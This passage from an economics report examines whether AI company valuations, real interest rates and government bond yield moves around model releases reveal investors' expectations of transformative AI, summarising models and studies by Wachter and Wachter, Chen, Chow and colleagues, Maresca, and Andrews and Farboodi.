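The solution is m = 2.7, which means managers are behaving as if AI had made the sector 2.7 times as productive. Because the sector accounted for only about 3% of output before the boom, this adds about 5% to the size of the economy by 2030. That is still far more than the productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years that the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 by counting the tasks AI could do.

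Wachter and Wachter also allow for further jumps of the same size, with a 50% chance of one in 2029 and a 50% chance of one in 2030.

| Their name for the scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI sector's share of output | Added to the economy by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 39% | 58% |

The probability-weighted average is a gain of about 26%, but only the 5% comes from the spending data. Wachter and Wachter chose a 50% chance because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, and they cite the wide spread of expert forecasts in support. Four fifths of the average gain therefore rests on an assumption about the future that company accounts cannot confirm. Some industry leaders expect even more. Elon Musk said in May 2026 that the economy would probably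 double in five or six years.

The figure of 2.7 also depends on the years included. Leaving out the estimate for 2027, the final year, lowers it to 2.0. Tracking the spending year by year instead gives a stock of $2.2 trillion at the end of 2027, 3.5 times the starting amount, because so much of the buying comes late. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that late spending makes their estimate too low.

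For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter use share prices. In May 2026 dividends on the S&P 500 were 1.06% of its price. With a required return of about 8% after inflation, the Gordon formula implies that investors expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. A 4% yearly chance of another 2.7-fold jump would produce that growth in the AI sector. This step is much weaker than the calculation from spending because it treats the whole index as if it grew like the AI sector and attributes the high price entirely to growth. If investors accept a 3% premium for the risk of shares instead of the 5% that Wachter and Wachter assume, the implied growth falls below 5% and the chance of a jump below 3%. If high prices reflect low required returns, as Cochrane argues, most of the result would disappear.

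### Whether managers know what they are doing

Wachter and Wachter say that their results depend on the five companies, taken together, not destroying value. They discuss two ways this assumption could fail. Managers may all be too optimistic, as telecoms companies were when they laid fibre in the late 1990s. The companies may also be in a race in which each invests as though it will win most of the market, so their plans cannot all succeed.

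To examine whether a race could explain the spending, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company as if it were the only survivor. The implied factor is 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle, so each would need a large gain to justify its spending. The spending could still reflect a race, because a company that expects to take customers from its rivals would also spend as if its productivity were rising. American robot makers built far too much capacity in a similar rush in the early 1980s.

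Managers can also invest less than the technology justifies, because they are cautious or their company is protecting a monopoly. The true gain would then be larger than 2.7-fold.

Outsiders can check one of the model's implications fairly soon. If the five companies own $2.2 trillion of equipment at the end of 2027 and need 40 cents a year from each dollar of it, the equipment must bring in about $860 billion a year after staff are paid, up from about $250 billion by the same calculation for 2022. Customers would have to provide the extra $600 billion a year, so sales of AI services are better evidence about the forecast than further increases in the companies' spending. Reports that OpenAI missed its revenue targets are slight evidence against the forecast, though sales can grow quickly and still miss a target.

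### Buying AI shares as insurance

High AI share prices may also reflect people's fear of losing wages to AI. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) sets out a model in which people pay extra for AI shares because the shares would do well if that happened.

In Chen's model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI productivity. The leap raises total consumption by 50% but halves an ordinary household's share of it, so the household consumes 75% of what it did before. The lost half of its share goes to the owners of AI companies. As in Pástor and Veronesi's model, an extra dollar matters much more to people when they are poorer, so it is worth about 3.2 times as much to the household after the leap as before.

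Dividends from AI companies more than triple in the same event, because they take a larger share of a larger economy. Dividends from other companies rise by only 20%. AI shares therefore pay the most when the household most needs money, as fire insurance does, so the household will pay more for them than their average payout would justify.

The household wants to insure itself fully against displacement by AI but can't, because founders and early investors hold much of the valuable equity and some of the companies that will displace workers don't exist yet. Listed AI shares are the only insurance available, and they cover only part of the risk, so people who want protection buy them. If people could buy every claim on AI, this extra demand for listed shares would largely disappear.

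| Yearly chance of a singularity | Price-dividend ratio, AI shares | Price-dividend ratio, other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

Part of the gap reflects higher expected dividends rather than the wish for insurance. If the household in the model valued a dollar equally before and after the leap, a 1% yearly chance of the leap would give price-dividend ratios of 11.8 for AI shares and 9.7 for others. AI shares would then cost about a fifth more relative to their dividends, instead of twice as much.

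If AI shares traded at twice the valuation ratio of other shares, an observer who used the same model but ignored investors' insurance motive would infer that the yearly chance of a drastic change was about 4%, when the true chance was 1%. The high price would still be evidence that investors took such a change seriously, but the observer would overestimate how likely they thought it was.

Chen chose the numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from data. His only market evidence is that the NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, which growing profits could also explain. AI agents generated all of the paper except the preface and most of an appendix. Chen warns in the preface that one result, on whether households would block AI development, is incorrect as written, but the price-dividend ratios above don't depend on it.

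A bigger difficulty for the insurance explanation is that wealthy people own most shares and depend less on wages than the clerical workers or programmers whom AI might replace. The people with the strongest reason to buy AI shares as insurance therefore have the least money to buy them. Ben-David and colleagues tested a similar explanation for the poor returns on specialised funds and found no support for it. Insurance may still explain a little of the price of AI shares. The evidence for this would be stronger if AI shares rose on news of job losses while other shares fell, and if the workers most at risk held more AI shares.

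### Adoption and market value among large companies

If AI raises profits, investors should place a higher value on companies that use it, regardless of who makes the chips. Yu and colleagues studied 510 companies that were in the S&P 500 at some point between 2016 and 2025. They extracted every paragraph about AI from the companies' annual reports and had the language model GPT-5-mini score each company from 1 (no sign of use) to 5 (AI embedded throughout the business). A score of 4 meant that the company used AI in production and expected financial results from it.

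In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, up from only 5% with either score in 2022. Technology companies made up about two thirds of those that scored 5. Roughly 4% of all other large companies had AI embedded to that degree, and 18% of the sample showed no sign of using AI.

The scores look reasonable. Across industries, their correlation is 0.76 with the Census Bureau's survey and 0.87 with 2025 spending on AI products recorded by Ramp, a corporate card provider. Annual reports are also more reliable than press releases, since American law forbids materially false statements in them. But a company can truthfully write a lot about AI when investors reward it for doing so.

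Yu and colleagues compared the scores with Tobin's q, the market value of a company relative to the book value of its assets. Average q was higher among companies with higher scores, but in their statistical analysis the link held only for technology companies. They do not claim that AI use raised the companies' value, and the link could have other explanations. Companies with better prospects have more money and more reason to adopt AI. Large technology companies already have the data and computing power it needs. Many of them also sell AI, so their market value reflects investors' hopes for AI makers and is little evidence of the benefits of using AI. A high q can also mean that investors have overpaid.

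Other results give little sign of a gain large enough to explain the valuations. Revenue per employee was no higher among companies that used more AI. Profit margins in the technology sector were 14.4% for companies that scored 1, 12.4% for those that scored 3 and 17.4% for those that scored 5. This dip and rise could be another J-curve, or the most profitable companies may be able to afford the most AI. Comparing different companies at different stages can't show which explanation is right.

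Apple is the hardest case to explain. It has spent cautiously on AI, and it was the only one of the seven largest American technology companies that did not score 5 in every year from 2023. Yet on 17 July 2026 it was worth $4.88 trillion and Nvidia $4.86 trillion, according to *Wall Street Couldn't Stop Buying Nvidia* (International Business Times, 2026). By 24 November Apple was ahead by more than a trillion dollars, according to *NVIDIA is comeback kid as shares rocket* (Mawson, 2026).

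### Transformative or merely profitable

Very high share prices for AI companies don't necessarily mean that investors expect transformative AI, because a profitable ordinary technology can justify the same prices. Transformative AI would change living standards, or threaten human survival, on a scale far beyond ordinary technologies. Suppose an AI company would be worth $2 trillion if AI turns out to be like earlier technologies and $20 trillion if it is transformative. If investors weight the two values by their probability, a market value of $3.4 trillion implies an 8% chance of transformative AI. If the ordinary case is worth $3 trillion, the same market value implies about a 2% chance, and if it is worth $3.4 trillion, it implies no chance. Nobody can value the ordinary case to within a trillion dollars, so the market value can't pin down the probability.

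The $20 trillion is even harder to estimate because it depends on how much of the gain the company keeps after competition, which Nordhaus estimates is usually very little. Share prices also respond to which supplier wins, as well as to how much the market grows. The chipmaker AMD rose 8.4% on 1 December 2026 after Waymo chose its processors for driverless taxis, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). Waymo needed processors from some supplier, so most of the rise reflected investors' expectations about AMD's share of the business rather than the number of driverless taxis.

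Even if listed companies kept their share of the gains, prices might not rise. In the part of their paper that allows required returns to adjust, Wachter and Wachter value a claim on everyone's future consumption at 49.5 times a year's consumption in every scenario, whether or not AI brings further jumps. People who expect to be much richer are less willing to save, so they demand a higher return, which in this model exactly cancels the higher growth. That result depends on an assumption about how readily people shift spending from one year to another. Faster growth would raise prices if people did so more readily than the model assumes, and lower them if less readily. Economists disagree about how readily people do this, so they can't say with confidence whether news of transformative AI should push the whole market up or down. AI companies could still gain relative to others if their share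 of profits rose.

The risk of extinction is even harder to detect in share prices. In Chen's model, both AI shares and other shares pay nothing after extinction. With a 1% yearly chance of a singularity, the price-dividend ratio of AI shares would fall from 26.5 to 20.5 if a fifth of singularities ended in extinction, and that of other shares would fall from 13.3 to 12.0. An observer might take the smaller AI premium to mean that investors expected less from AI, when they had become more afraid of it. Interest rates avoid some of these problems, since the return on a government bond doesn't depend on which company wins.

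AI share prices are more informative about smaller questions, such as whether demand for chips will grow over the next year or whether one supplier will gain on another. Nvidia's price in December 2026 doesn't imply anything transformative, because profit growth of 5% a year would justify it. A much larger boom would also justify it if investors expected the boom to end badly for chip sellers.

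## Why transformative AI should show up in interest rates, and why it might not

A government bond pays the same amount no matter which company earns the most from AI. In a January 2023 online essay, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that bonds are therefore a better guide than shares to expectations of transformative AI.

They argue that if investors expected transformative AI within a few decades, long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after expected inflation, would be much higher than they are. Rates would be higher whether investors expected AI to make people rich or to kill them, because either prospect gives people less reason to save.

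The most direct measure of real rates is the yield on TIPS, US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it today and holds it until the government repays it. When a bond's price falls, its yield rises.

### What goes into the rate

Lenders give up spending now so that they can spend later, and the interest rate has to make that worthwhile. The standard formula in Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, can be written with extinction risk as a separate term:

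r = ρ + γg − ½γ²v + δ

Here r is the yearly real interest rate, and ρ is impatience, people's preference for having things sooner even if they will be no richer later. The term g is expected yearly growth in consumption, and v is the variance of that growth, a measure of its uncertainty. The term γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction.

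Growth raises the rate because people who expect to be richer have less reason to save. If γ is 1, someone whose spending doubles values an extra dollar half as much. Suppose this person spends $50,000 this year and expects to spend $65,000 next year, 30% more. A dollar next year is worth 77 cents to them today, so they will lend $100 only if they get back about $130, plus a dollar or so for impatience.

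In the benign case, Chow and colleagues define AI as transformative if it makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. With γ at 1 and impatience at 1%, the real interest rate is 3% when growth is 2%, and 31% when growth is 30%. Economists usually put γ between 0.5 and 5. At 30% growth, even a γ of 0.5 gives a rate of 16%, while real rates in the data for the 2023 essay never went above 5%.

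These figures hold only if people know the growth rate for certain. Uncertainty lowers the interest rate, because people save more when they might end up poor. If γ is 2 and the standard deviation of growth is 20 percentage points, uncertainty lowers the rate by 8 points, enough to offset a rise in expected growth from 2% to 6%.

The possibility that AI leaves people worse off can lower interest rates even if they expect to be richer on average. Suppose AI is equally likely to double their consumption or halve it, making them 25% richer on average. With γ at 1, a future dollar is worth half as much to them as a dollar today if their consumption doubles and twice as much if it halves, which averages to 25% more. They therefore want to save more, and the interest rate falls.

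If AI can only make people richer, uncertainty weakens the effect of growth on interest rates but doesn't reverse it. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that consumption doubles, and otherwise nothing changes. Average growth rises by 5 points, but the interest rate rises by only about 2.5 points, because in the other 95% of cases a future dollar is worth as much as before.

In Wachter and Wachter's model of AI investment, expected long-run growth is about 7% a year but comes with large risks, and the safe interest rate rises by about half a percentage point. If growth were certain to rise from 2% to 7%, the rate would rise by 5 percentage points with a γ of 1.

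The last term, extinction risk, raises the interest rate almost one for one. If there is a 1% chance each year that humanity goes extinct, lenders want about one extra percentage point of interest, because they might not be alive to spend the repayment. The risk of a catastrophe that people survive lowers the rate, because they would need their savings afterwards.

### How much probability a long-term yield can hide

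A long-term yield spreads a risk over many years, so even a large chance of transformative AI may move it only a little. Suppose lenders think there is a probability p that money due in T years will be worthless to them, because they will be dead or because they will be so rich that one more dollar hardly matters. They will then pay only (1 − p) times the old price for the bond, and its yearly yield rises by:

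−ln(1 − p) / T

For example, a bond that repays $100 in 30 years costs about $55 at a yield of 2%. If lenders see a 20% chance that the money will be worthless, they will pay only about $44, which raises the yield by 0.74 percentage points. The table gives the rise for other cases.

| Chance that the money will be worthless | Repayment in 10 years | Repayment in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
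| 20% | 2.2 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 23 | 7.7 |

Treating money as worthless after explosive growth is a reasonable approximation for long bonds. If growth of 30% a year began ten years from now and lasted twenty years, consumption would rise 190-fold. With γ at 1, an extra dollar would then be worth about half a cent. Growth of 11% a year over the same period would raise consumption eightfold and cut the dollar's value to about an eighth, so the table slightly overstates the effect of a milder boom.

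The effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI on a 30-year yield therefore can't be distinguished from ordinary movements in interest rates. A ten-year yield is much more sensitive, and if investors believed transformative AI was more likely than not within a decade, the effect on that yield would be very hard to miss.

### Growth and interest rates in 89 countries

Nobody has observed how bond markets react to expected growth of 30%, so the evidence comes from much smaller differences in expected growth. Chow and colleagues used Consensus Economics surveys, in which professional forecasters predict growth and inflation over ten years in 89 countries. They measured real interest rates from inflation-linked bonds where these exist, and elsewhere by subtracting the forecasters' expected inflation from the yields on ordinary bonds. In both cases they also subtracted an estimate of government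 default risk.

The table gives the rise in the ten-year real rate associated with each extra percentage point of expected growth. The ranges cover growth in national output and in consumption.

| Comparison | Inflation-linked bonds | Ordinary bonds minus expected inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Level of expected growth | 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Change from one survey to the next | 0.50 to 0.99 | 0.23 to 0.42 |
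| Change over two years | 0.41 to 0.44 | 0.28 to 0.33 |
| Change over five years | 0.40 to 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.89 |

Chow and colleagues consider the estimates from changes more reliable than those from levels, and the estimates from changes average 0.53. If that relationship held for much larger changes in expected growth, a rise from 2% to 30% would raise real rates by about 15 percentage points, half as much as the formula gives with γ at 1. Even the weakest estimate would imply a rise of about 5 points.

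But that extrapolates a long way from small changes. To keep out unreliable data, Chow and colleagues dropped cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, though including them did not change the direction of the results. In normal times, growth expectations also explain only 1% to 10% of the changes in real rates.

Higher real interest rates, measured by yields on inflation-linked bonds, also tended to precede faster actual growth over the next ten years in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and over the next fifteen and twenty years in the United States and Britain. By this relationship, the American ten-year real yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022 implied growth of 2.6% a year over the following decade. Chow and colleagues warn against taking that figure seriously because there are very few independent observations. American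 inflation-linked yields go back only to 1999, and the ten-year periods overlap, so those starting in 2005 and 2006 have nine years in common.

The abstract of a December 2024 version, reposted in Climateer Investing's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), makes the stronger claim that higher growth expectations cause higher real rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) reports that the June 2026 version also finds a link between medium-term real rates and both expected and actual growth, and contrasts this with earlier studies that found a modest or even negative link.

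One such study, summarised in Econbrowser's *What is the new normal for the real interest rate?* (2015), found little evidence that long-run growth is the main influence on real interest rates. In most countries it covered, rates were significantly higher before the First World War than they have been since.

Chow and colleagues attribute the weak results mainly to poor measurement. Most historical studies estimate expected inflation from past inflation. In September 2023 that method would have put expected US inflation at about 3.7%, when professional forecasters expected 2.7%. Old government bonds also carried default risk, which probably explains why measured rates jumped during the Napoleonic wars. In studies of short-term rates, central banks also hide the long-run relationship between rates and growth, because raising rates slows growth for a while.

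These criticisms apply less to a comparison in the San Francisco Fed's *Does Slower Growth Imply Lower Interest Rates?*, which used forecasters' own projections. Private forecasters had cut their expectations of long-run growth without changing their long-run projections of the real short-term rate. This was one episode in one country, but it suggests that forecasters don't always connect growth with interest rates.

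There is even less evidence that extinction risk raises interest rates, and the best of it concerns individuals. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. Americans who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people who expect to die sooner invest less in the future. Chow and colleagues found essentially no research on how bond markets price a risk to everyone at once.

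### Whether a future dollar will be worth less

Growth raises interest rates only if it makes an extra dollar less valuable to people. In *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, published on the economist Tyler Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, the writer Nicholas Decker argues that it may not. Growth brings better and entirely new goods as well as more of the old ones. If the things money can buy improve quickly enough, a dollar may be worth more in the future, and people would save to have more dollars later. Interest rates could therefore fall as very advanced AI arrives.

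Suppose people expect AI to produce a $200,000 treatment in 2040 that adds ten healthy years to a life. Someone with an ordinary income would have a strong reason to save for it. But if AI also raised incomes a hundredfold, almost everyone could pay for the treatment from a few weeks' earnings and would not need to save. The objection is therefore strongest if valuable new goods arrive well before most people become rich, or if new goods keep appearing that are expensive even for the rich.

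Chow and colleagues accept in the 2023 paper that new goods could keep an extra dollar valuable no matter how much consumption grows. A commenter in the online discussion *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* replies that a growth boom would probably still make extra money less valuable, and that most investors who foresaw a boom would expect this. On this view, the possibility of new goods weakens the argument without refuting it. Bond prices depend on what investors expect, and few investors are likely to save more today because of goods that nobody has invented.

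People may also care mainly about how they compare with others. If they cared only about this, growth that made everyone richer at the same rate would leave an extra dollar as valuable as before, and interest rates would not move. Neither this argument nor Decker's objection applies to the risk of extinction, which would still raise rates.

### Who ends up with the money

The formula treats the whole population as one person, but AI could enrich the owners of capital while workers lose their wages. That could push interest rates up or down, depending on how people respond.

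*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households competing for control of AI. They work, save and hold either capital, such as machines and buildings, or bonds. They don't know when AI will arrive, and the probability for each year comes from published forecasts. When AI arrives, it takes over all human work, and productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. Wages then go to whoever controls the AI, and a household with 10% more capital than average at that moment gets 10% more of the AI's labour. Each household therefore saves more beforehand to get ahead. Because they all do this, none gains on the others, and all consume less until AI arrives.

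In Maresca's model, this race raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without it. Rates rise because bonds, unlike capital, give households no claim on AI labour, so households hold bonds only if they pay enough interest to make up for that. Extra saving usually lowers interest rates, and the return on machines and buildings does fall in the model.

The result depends heavily on that assumption. If bonds counted towards a household's share of AI labour just as capital does, bonds would not need to pay extra, and the additional saving would lower interest rates. Maresca also assumes that every household has the same beliefs about when AI will arrive. He takes these beliefs from forecasts by people who follow AI closely, and notes that most households probably have no such expectations.

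Maresca reached nearly the opposite result in a second paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. In this model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors require for holding shares instead of safe assets, rises from 6% to more than 20%. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if AI spreads very quickly.

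The difference comes from people who live on their wages and don't own shares. They expect AI to reduce their income, so they save as much as they can in safe assets, as Maresca explains in a passage quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*. More generally, according to Andrews and Farboodi, if the people who set the price of safe bonds don't share in the gains from AI, their consumption can fall while the economy booms, and bond yields then reflect their prospects instead of the average. Maresca regards his two papers as the two ends of the range of theoretical possibilities.

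Chow and colleagues had partly answered this in their 2023 essay. They argued that asset prices reflect investors' views roughly in proportion to their wealth, so the choices of the few who expect to become very rich would dominate. Those people would want to borrow and spend now, which would push rates up. They also doubted that the whole economy could grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting.

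Their first reply is strong if the people who will become rich are confident that they will. An investor who expects an AI fortune should be glad to borrow at an interest rate near zero. But the equity premium in Maresca's second model is above 20%, which implies that shareholders see their fortunes as very risky, so even they have a reason to keep some safe assets. The second reply is weaker against his model, which needs growth of only 11%.

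In a related argument by the economist Ricardo Caballero, as Andrews and Farboodi summarise it, interest rates can fall without anyone becoming poorer. AI raises the value of shares, which mostly belong to wealthy households. These households save a larger fraction of their money as they get richer. If $100 billion of income goes to households that save 40% of it instead of households that save 5%, yearly saving rises by $35 billion. The extra saving lowers interest rates, which supports high share prices and more investment in AI.

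This more directly challenges Chow and colleagues' reply, which assumes that people who expect to be rich will want to spend more today. If they prefer to keep accumulating wealth, that lowers interest rates instead of raising them.

Borrowing by AI companies instead pushes interest rates up. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin cites Meta's bond issue of about $27 billion, which he understood to be the largest ever by a company with a good credit rating. Whether AI raises or lowers rates may therefore depend on whether companies spend money on data centres faster than the newly rich save it.

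### A bet that takes decades to pay

Low real rates are evidence against early transformative AI only if investors who expect it can profit from mispriced bonds and, in doing so, correct the prices. Chow and colleagues estimated that if bond prices were wrong, investors could make roughly $1 trillion in the US government bond market alone by betting that real rates would rise.

An online essay, *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, disputes this. (EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can.) The essay argues that a bet on AGI arriving soon ties up an investor's money until it is no longer useful to them, because they are either dead or too rich to care. An investor who expects AGI soon would do better to spend more now. But no individual can spend enough to move world interest rates,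 which would react only if tens of millions of people changed how much they save.

An investor can profit before anyone knows whether AI will transform the economy, though, if other investors come to expect that it will and push up interest rates. If the yield on a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years rises by 2 percentage points, its price falls by about 45%. Someone who had borrowed the bond and sold it could then buy it back for little more than half the price.

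But the change of mind may take many years. In the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin accepts that markets correct errors less well when a bet takes a long time to pay off. He gives the example of betting markets four years before an American presidential election, when contracts on people with no chance of winning trade at surprisingly high prices. Few traders want to tie up money for four years to collect a small profit. A trader betting on higher real rates may also lose everything if a recession temporarily pushes rates down, even if the forecast about AI is right.

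People who expect rapid progress in AI have also been able to make a more profitable bet on AI shares than on interest rates. A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* noted that Chow and colleagues put the long-term cumulative return from betting on real rates at 162%, while Nvidia's shares had risen by about 161% in less than a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose arguments with Halperin inspired the 2023 essay, later started an investment fund that had about $1.5 billion by September 2025. He expects interest rates to rise once bond traders adopt his view, but his fund is tiny compared with a bond market worth many trillions of dollars.

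Such beliefs are hard to trade on, which weakens the evidence from 30-year bonds more than that from short-term ones. If transformative AI were likely within five years, a correct bet would pay off quickly, and the required change in yields would be large enough to attract many traders. If it were likely only in the 2050s, yields could stay wrong for a long time without anyone losing much money.

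### Yields and forecasts in 2026

The American 30-year real yield was 2.75% on 31 March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years, Halperin said in the Mercatus interview. In March 2022 the 30-year real yield was below zero and the ten-year real yield was below −1%, and by the end of that year both were 1.6%. Halperin considered the March 2026 level normal by historical standards and far below what he would expect if investors believed in explosive growth.

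Many AI forecasters expect very advanced AI much sooner than these yields seem to imply. Since autumn 2023, the combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where people submit predictions, has put the chance of human-level AI before 2040 above 95%, according to Andrews and Farboodi. Halperin said in the Mercatus interview that some people take seriously the possibility of 30% growth within five years.

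If investors believed there was a 50% chance that money would be worthless to them within ten years, the 30-year yield would be at least 2.3 points higher than without that belief. A yield of 2.75% would then leave about 0.45% for impatience, ordinary growth and everything else. That is low, but the 30-year yield averaged only 0.7% in 2022, so the yield alone doesn't rule out such a belief.

The same belief would add 6.9 percentage points to the ten-year yield, putting it far outside the range Chow and colleagues found in any of their data. Halperin said in March 2026 that markets were not pricing in explosive growth over the next five or ten years, and perhaps not over the next twenty.

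An investor can also accept the forecasts and still buy bonds. Human-level AI alone would not make money worthless, because companies would still have to adopt it, build power plants and factories, and deal with governments. If an investor saw a 50% chance of such AI within a few years, but only a 20% chance that it would then make money worthless within the decade, the combined chance would be 10%. That would add about one percentage point to a ten-year yield and about a third of a point to a 30-year yield, which is too little to stand out.

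Some writers have drawn stronger conclusions from yields than the formula allows. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cited a one-year real rate of 1.2% as completely inconsistent with AGI within twenty years. But a one-year rate depends almost entirely on what people expect over the next year, so it could be low even if everyone expected AGI in 2040. The paper's other figure, a 30-year real yield of 1.6%, is more relevant, though by the formula it can still be consistent with a substantial probability of AGI.

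The rise in yields since 2022 is also weak evidence that investors have come to expect transformative AI. If AI explained all of the 1.15-percentage-point rise in the 30-year yield between the end of 2022 and March 2026, that would imply investors saw a 29% chance that money would be worthless by the mid-2050s. Halperin thinks the rise since 2020 probably has little to do with AI and mostly reflects central banks' efforts to bring down inflation.

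Ordinary forces have moved real rates by similar amounts before. Rachel and Smith, in *Are Low Rates Here to Stay*, attributed about one percentage point of an earlier fall in world real rates to lower growth expectations and about 0.9 points to demographic change. TIPS yields also include compensation for the risk that real rates will change and for TIPS being harder to sell than ordinary government bonds. Heavy borrowing to build data centres could raise yields even if lenders expected AI to be an ordinary, profitable technology.

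Growth forecasts can help separate these explanations. In September 2025 Halperin said that banks and consultancies had, on average, left their ten-year growth forecasts roughly unchanged, although a few individual forecasters had become much more optimistic. If those averages and ten-year real yields rose sharply at the same time, without a rise in expected inflation, expectations of AI would be a much more likely cause of the higher yields than central banks.

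## How bond yields move when AI models are released

Changes in yields around AI news with a known date are easier to interpret than the level of yields, which many other forces affect. If investors take transformative AI seriously and learn something about it from a new model, government bond yields should move differently around the model's release than at other times. Andrews and Farboodi tested this, and in the July 2026 version of their paper they report that yields tended to fall around releases.

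The researchers studied bonds rather than shares because share prices also move with expected profits. A government bond's payments are fixed, so if investors consider the bond safe, its price changes only when they value future money differently.

### Thirty release dates

Andrews and Farboodi chose OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI because their models most often ranked near the top of Arena, a leaderboard based on people's choices between two models' answers. The sample runs from 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 11 December 2025, when it released GPT-5.2. It contains 31 major releases on 30 dates, because GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model came out on the same day. Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025.

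The study measured yields over two windows, covering 15 and 30 trading days (about three and six weeks) on either side of a release. The windows start before the release because some outsiders see a model early. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had access to GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did.

Thirty of the longer windows would fill 1,830 trading days if they didn't overlap, but the whole period has only about 820. The main analysis therefore follows a regression method from *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026), which treats each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of all nearby releases. For example, 8 August 2025 was three trading days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and one trading day after OpenAI released GPT-5. The regression divides that day's change between a "three days after" effect and a "one day after" effect, and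 estimates both using all the releases. This is accurate only if the effects add up and are similar for every release.

In a simple average over the 30 dates, yields fell by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. A ten-basis-point fall raises the price of a bond that makes a single payment in ten years by about 1%, and the price of one that pays in 30 years by about 3%.

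Some releases disappoint people who expected faster progress, so Andrews and Farboodi also sorted them by whether they seemed to signal faster or slower progress than expected. On Metaculus, more than 1,900 people have forecast when a single AI system will be able to pass a demanding conversation test, control robots and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved earlier at the time of 17 releases and later at the time of 13.

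### Separating a reaction from chance

Yields move every day for many reasons, so an average fall of ten basis points over only 30 dates could be luck. Andrews and Farboodi used two tests to estimate how likely that is.

The permutation test reruns the regression with random dates in place of the real release dates. Each of its 5,000 runs uses one random trading day from 2022, six from 2023, seven from 2024 and sixteen from 2025. If 100 runs produce a larger fall in yields than the real dates do, the chance of such a fall is about 2%. Doubling this, because a large rise would also have counted as a reaction, gives a p-value of 0.04, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases have no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

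The permutation test assumes that companies release models at random times within a year, but they often release them close together. For example, OpenAI, xAI and Google all released models between 12 and 18 November 2025. The time-shift test keeps the real dates, and therefore their clustering, and slides the whole history of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days, which gives 398 false alignments. It assumes that yields behave in much the same way throughout the period. Neighbouring shifts give almost the same answer, so 398 shifts provide much less evidence than 398 independent trials, and the p-value formula divides by 200 to allow for this. If 7 shifts produce a larger fall in yields than the real alignment, the p-value is 0.08, compared with about 0.04 from a simple count. The test also needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so it leaves out releases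 after 7 July 2025 and uses only 22 of the 30 dates.

Both tests produce a separate p-value for each maturity and type of bond, so a few will look significant by luck. The p-values in the table are corrected for this by comparing the largest fall at any maturity with the largest fall in each random set or shift.

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time-shift, 15 days | Time-shift, 30 days |
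|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 where the forecast moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 where the forecast moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

### How strong the result is

For all 30 releases together, the evidence is suggestive at best. Only one of the four p-values is below 0.05, and it comes from the 15-day window, although Andrews and Farboodi treat the 30-day window as their baseline. Their rule for combining the two windows is to double the smaller p-value, which gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.160 for the time-shift test.

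Yields begin to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release, and Andrews and Farboodi suggest that this is because information leaks early. Some does, but two or three weeks is a long time. Björkegren notes that traders on a prediction market began to expect GPT-5 only four days before it appeared, though rumours about its quality had circulated for months. The same pattern would appear if companies happened to release models while yields were already falling for other reasons.

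The result did hold up in several other checks. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before GPT-4 was released, and a shock like that could have produced the whole average fall in yields. But for the 17 good-news releases, the falls remained similar when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any one date. Dropping two or three dates left the direction unchanged, though some combinations made the result statistically insignificant. The falls at longer maturities also remained after controls for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. They were unusual compared with yield changes around Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports, Treasury auctions and technology conferences.

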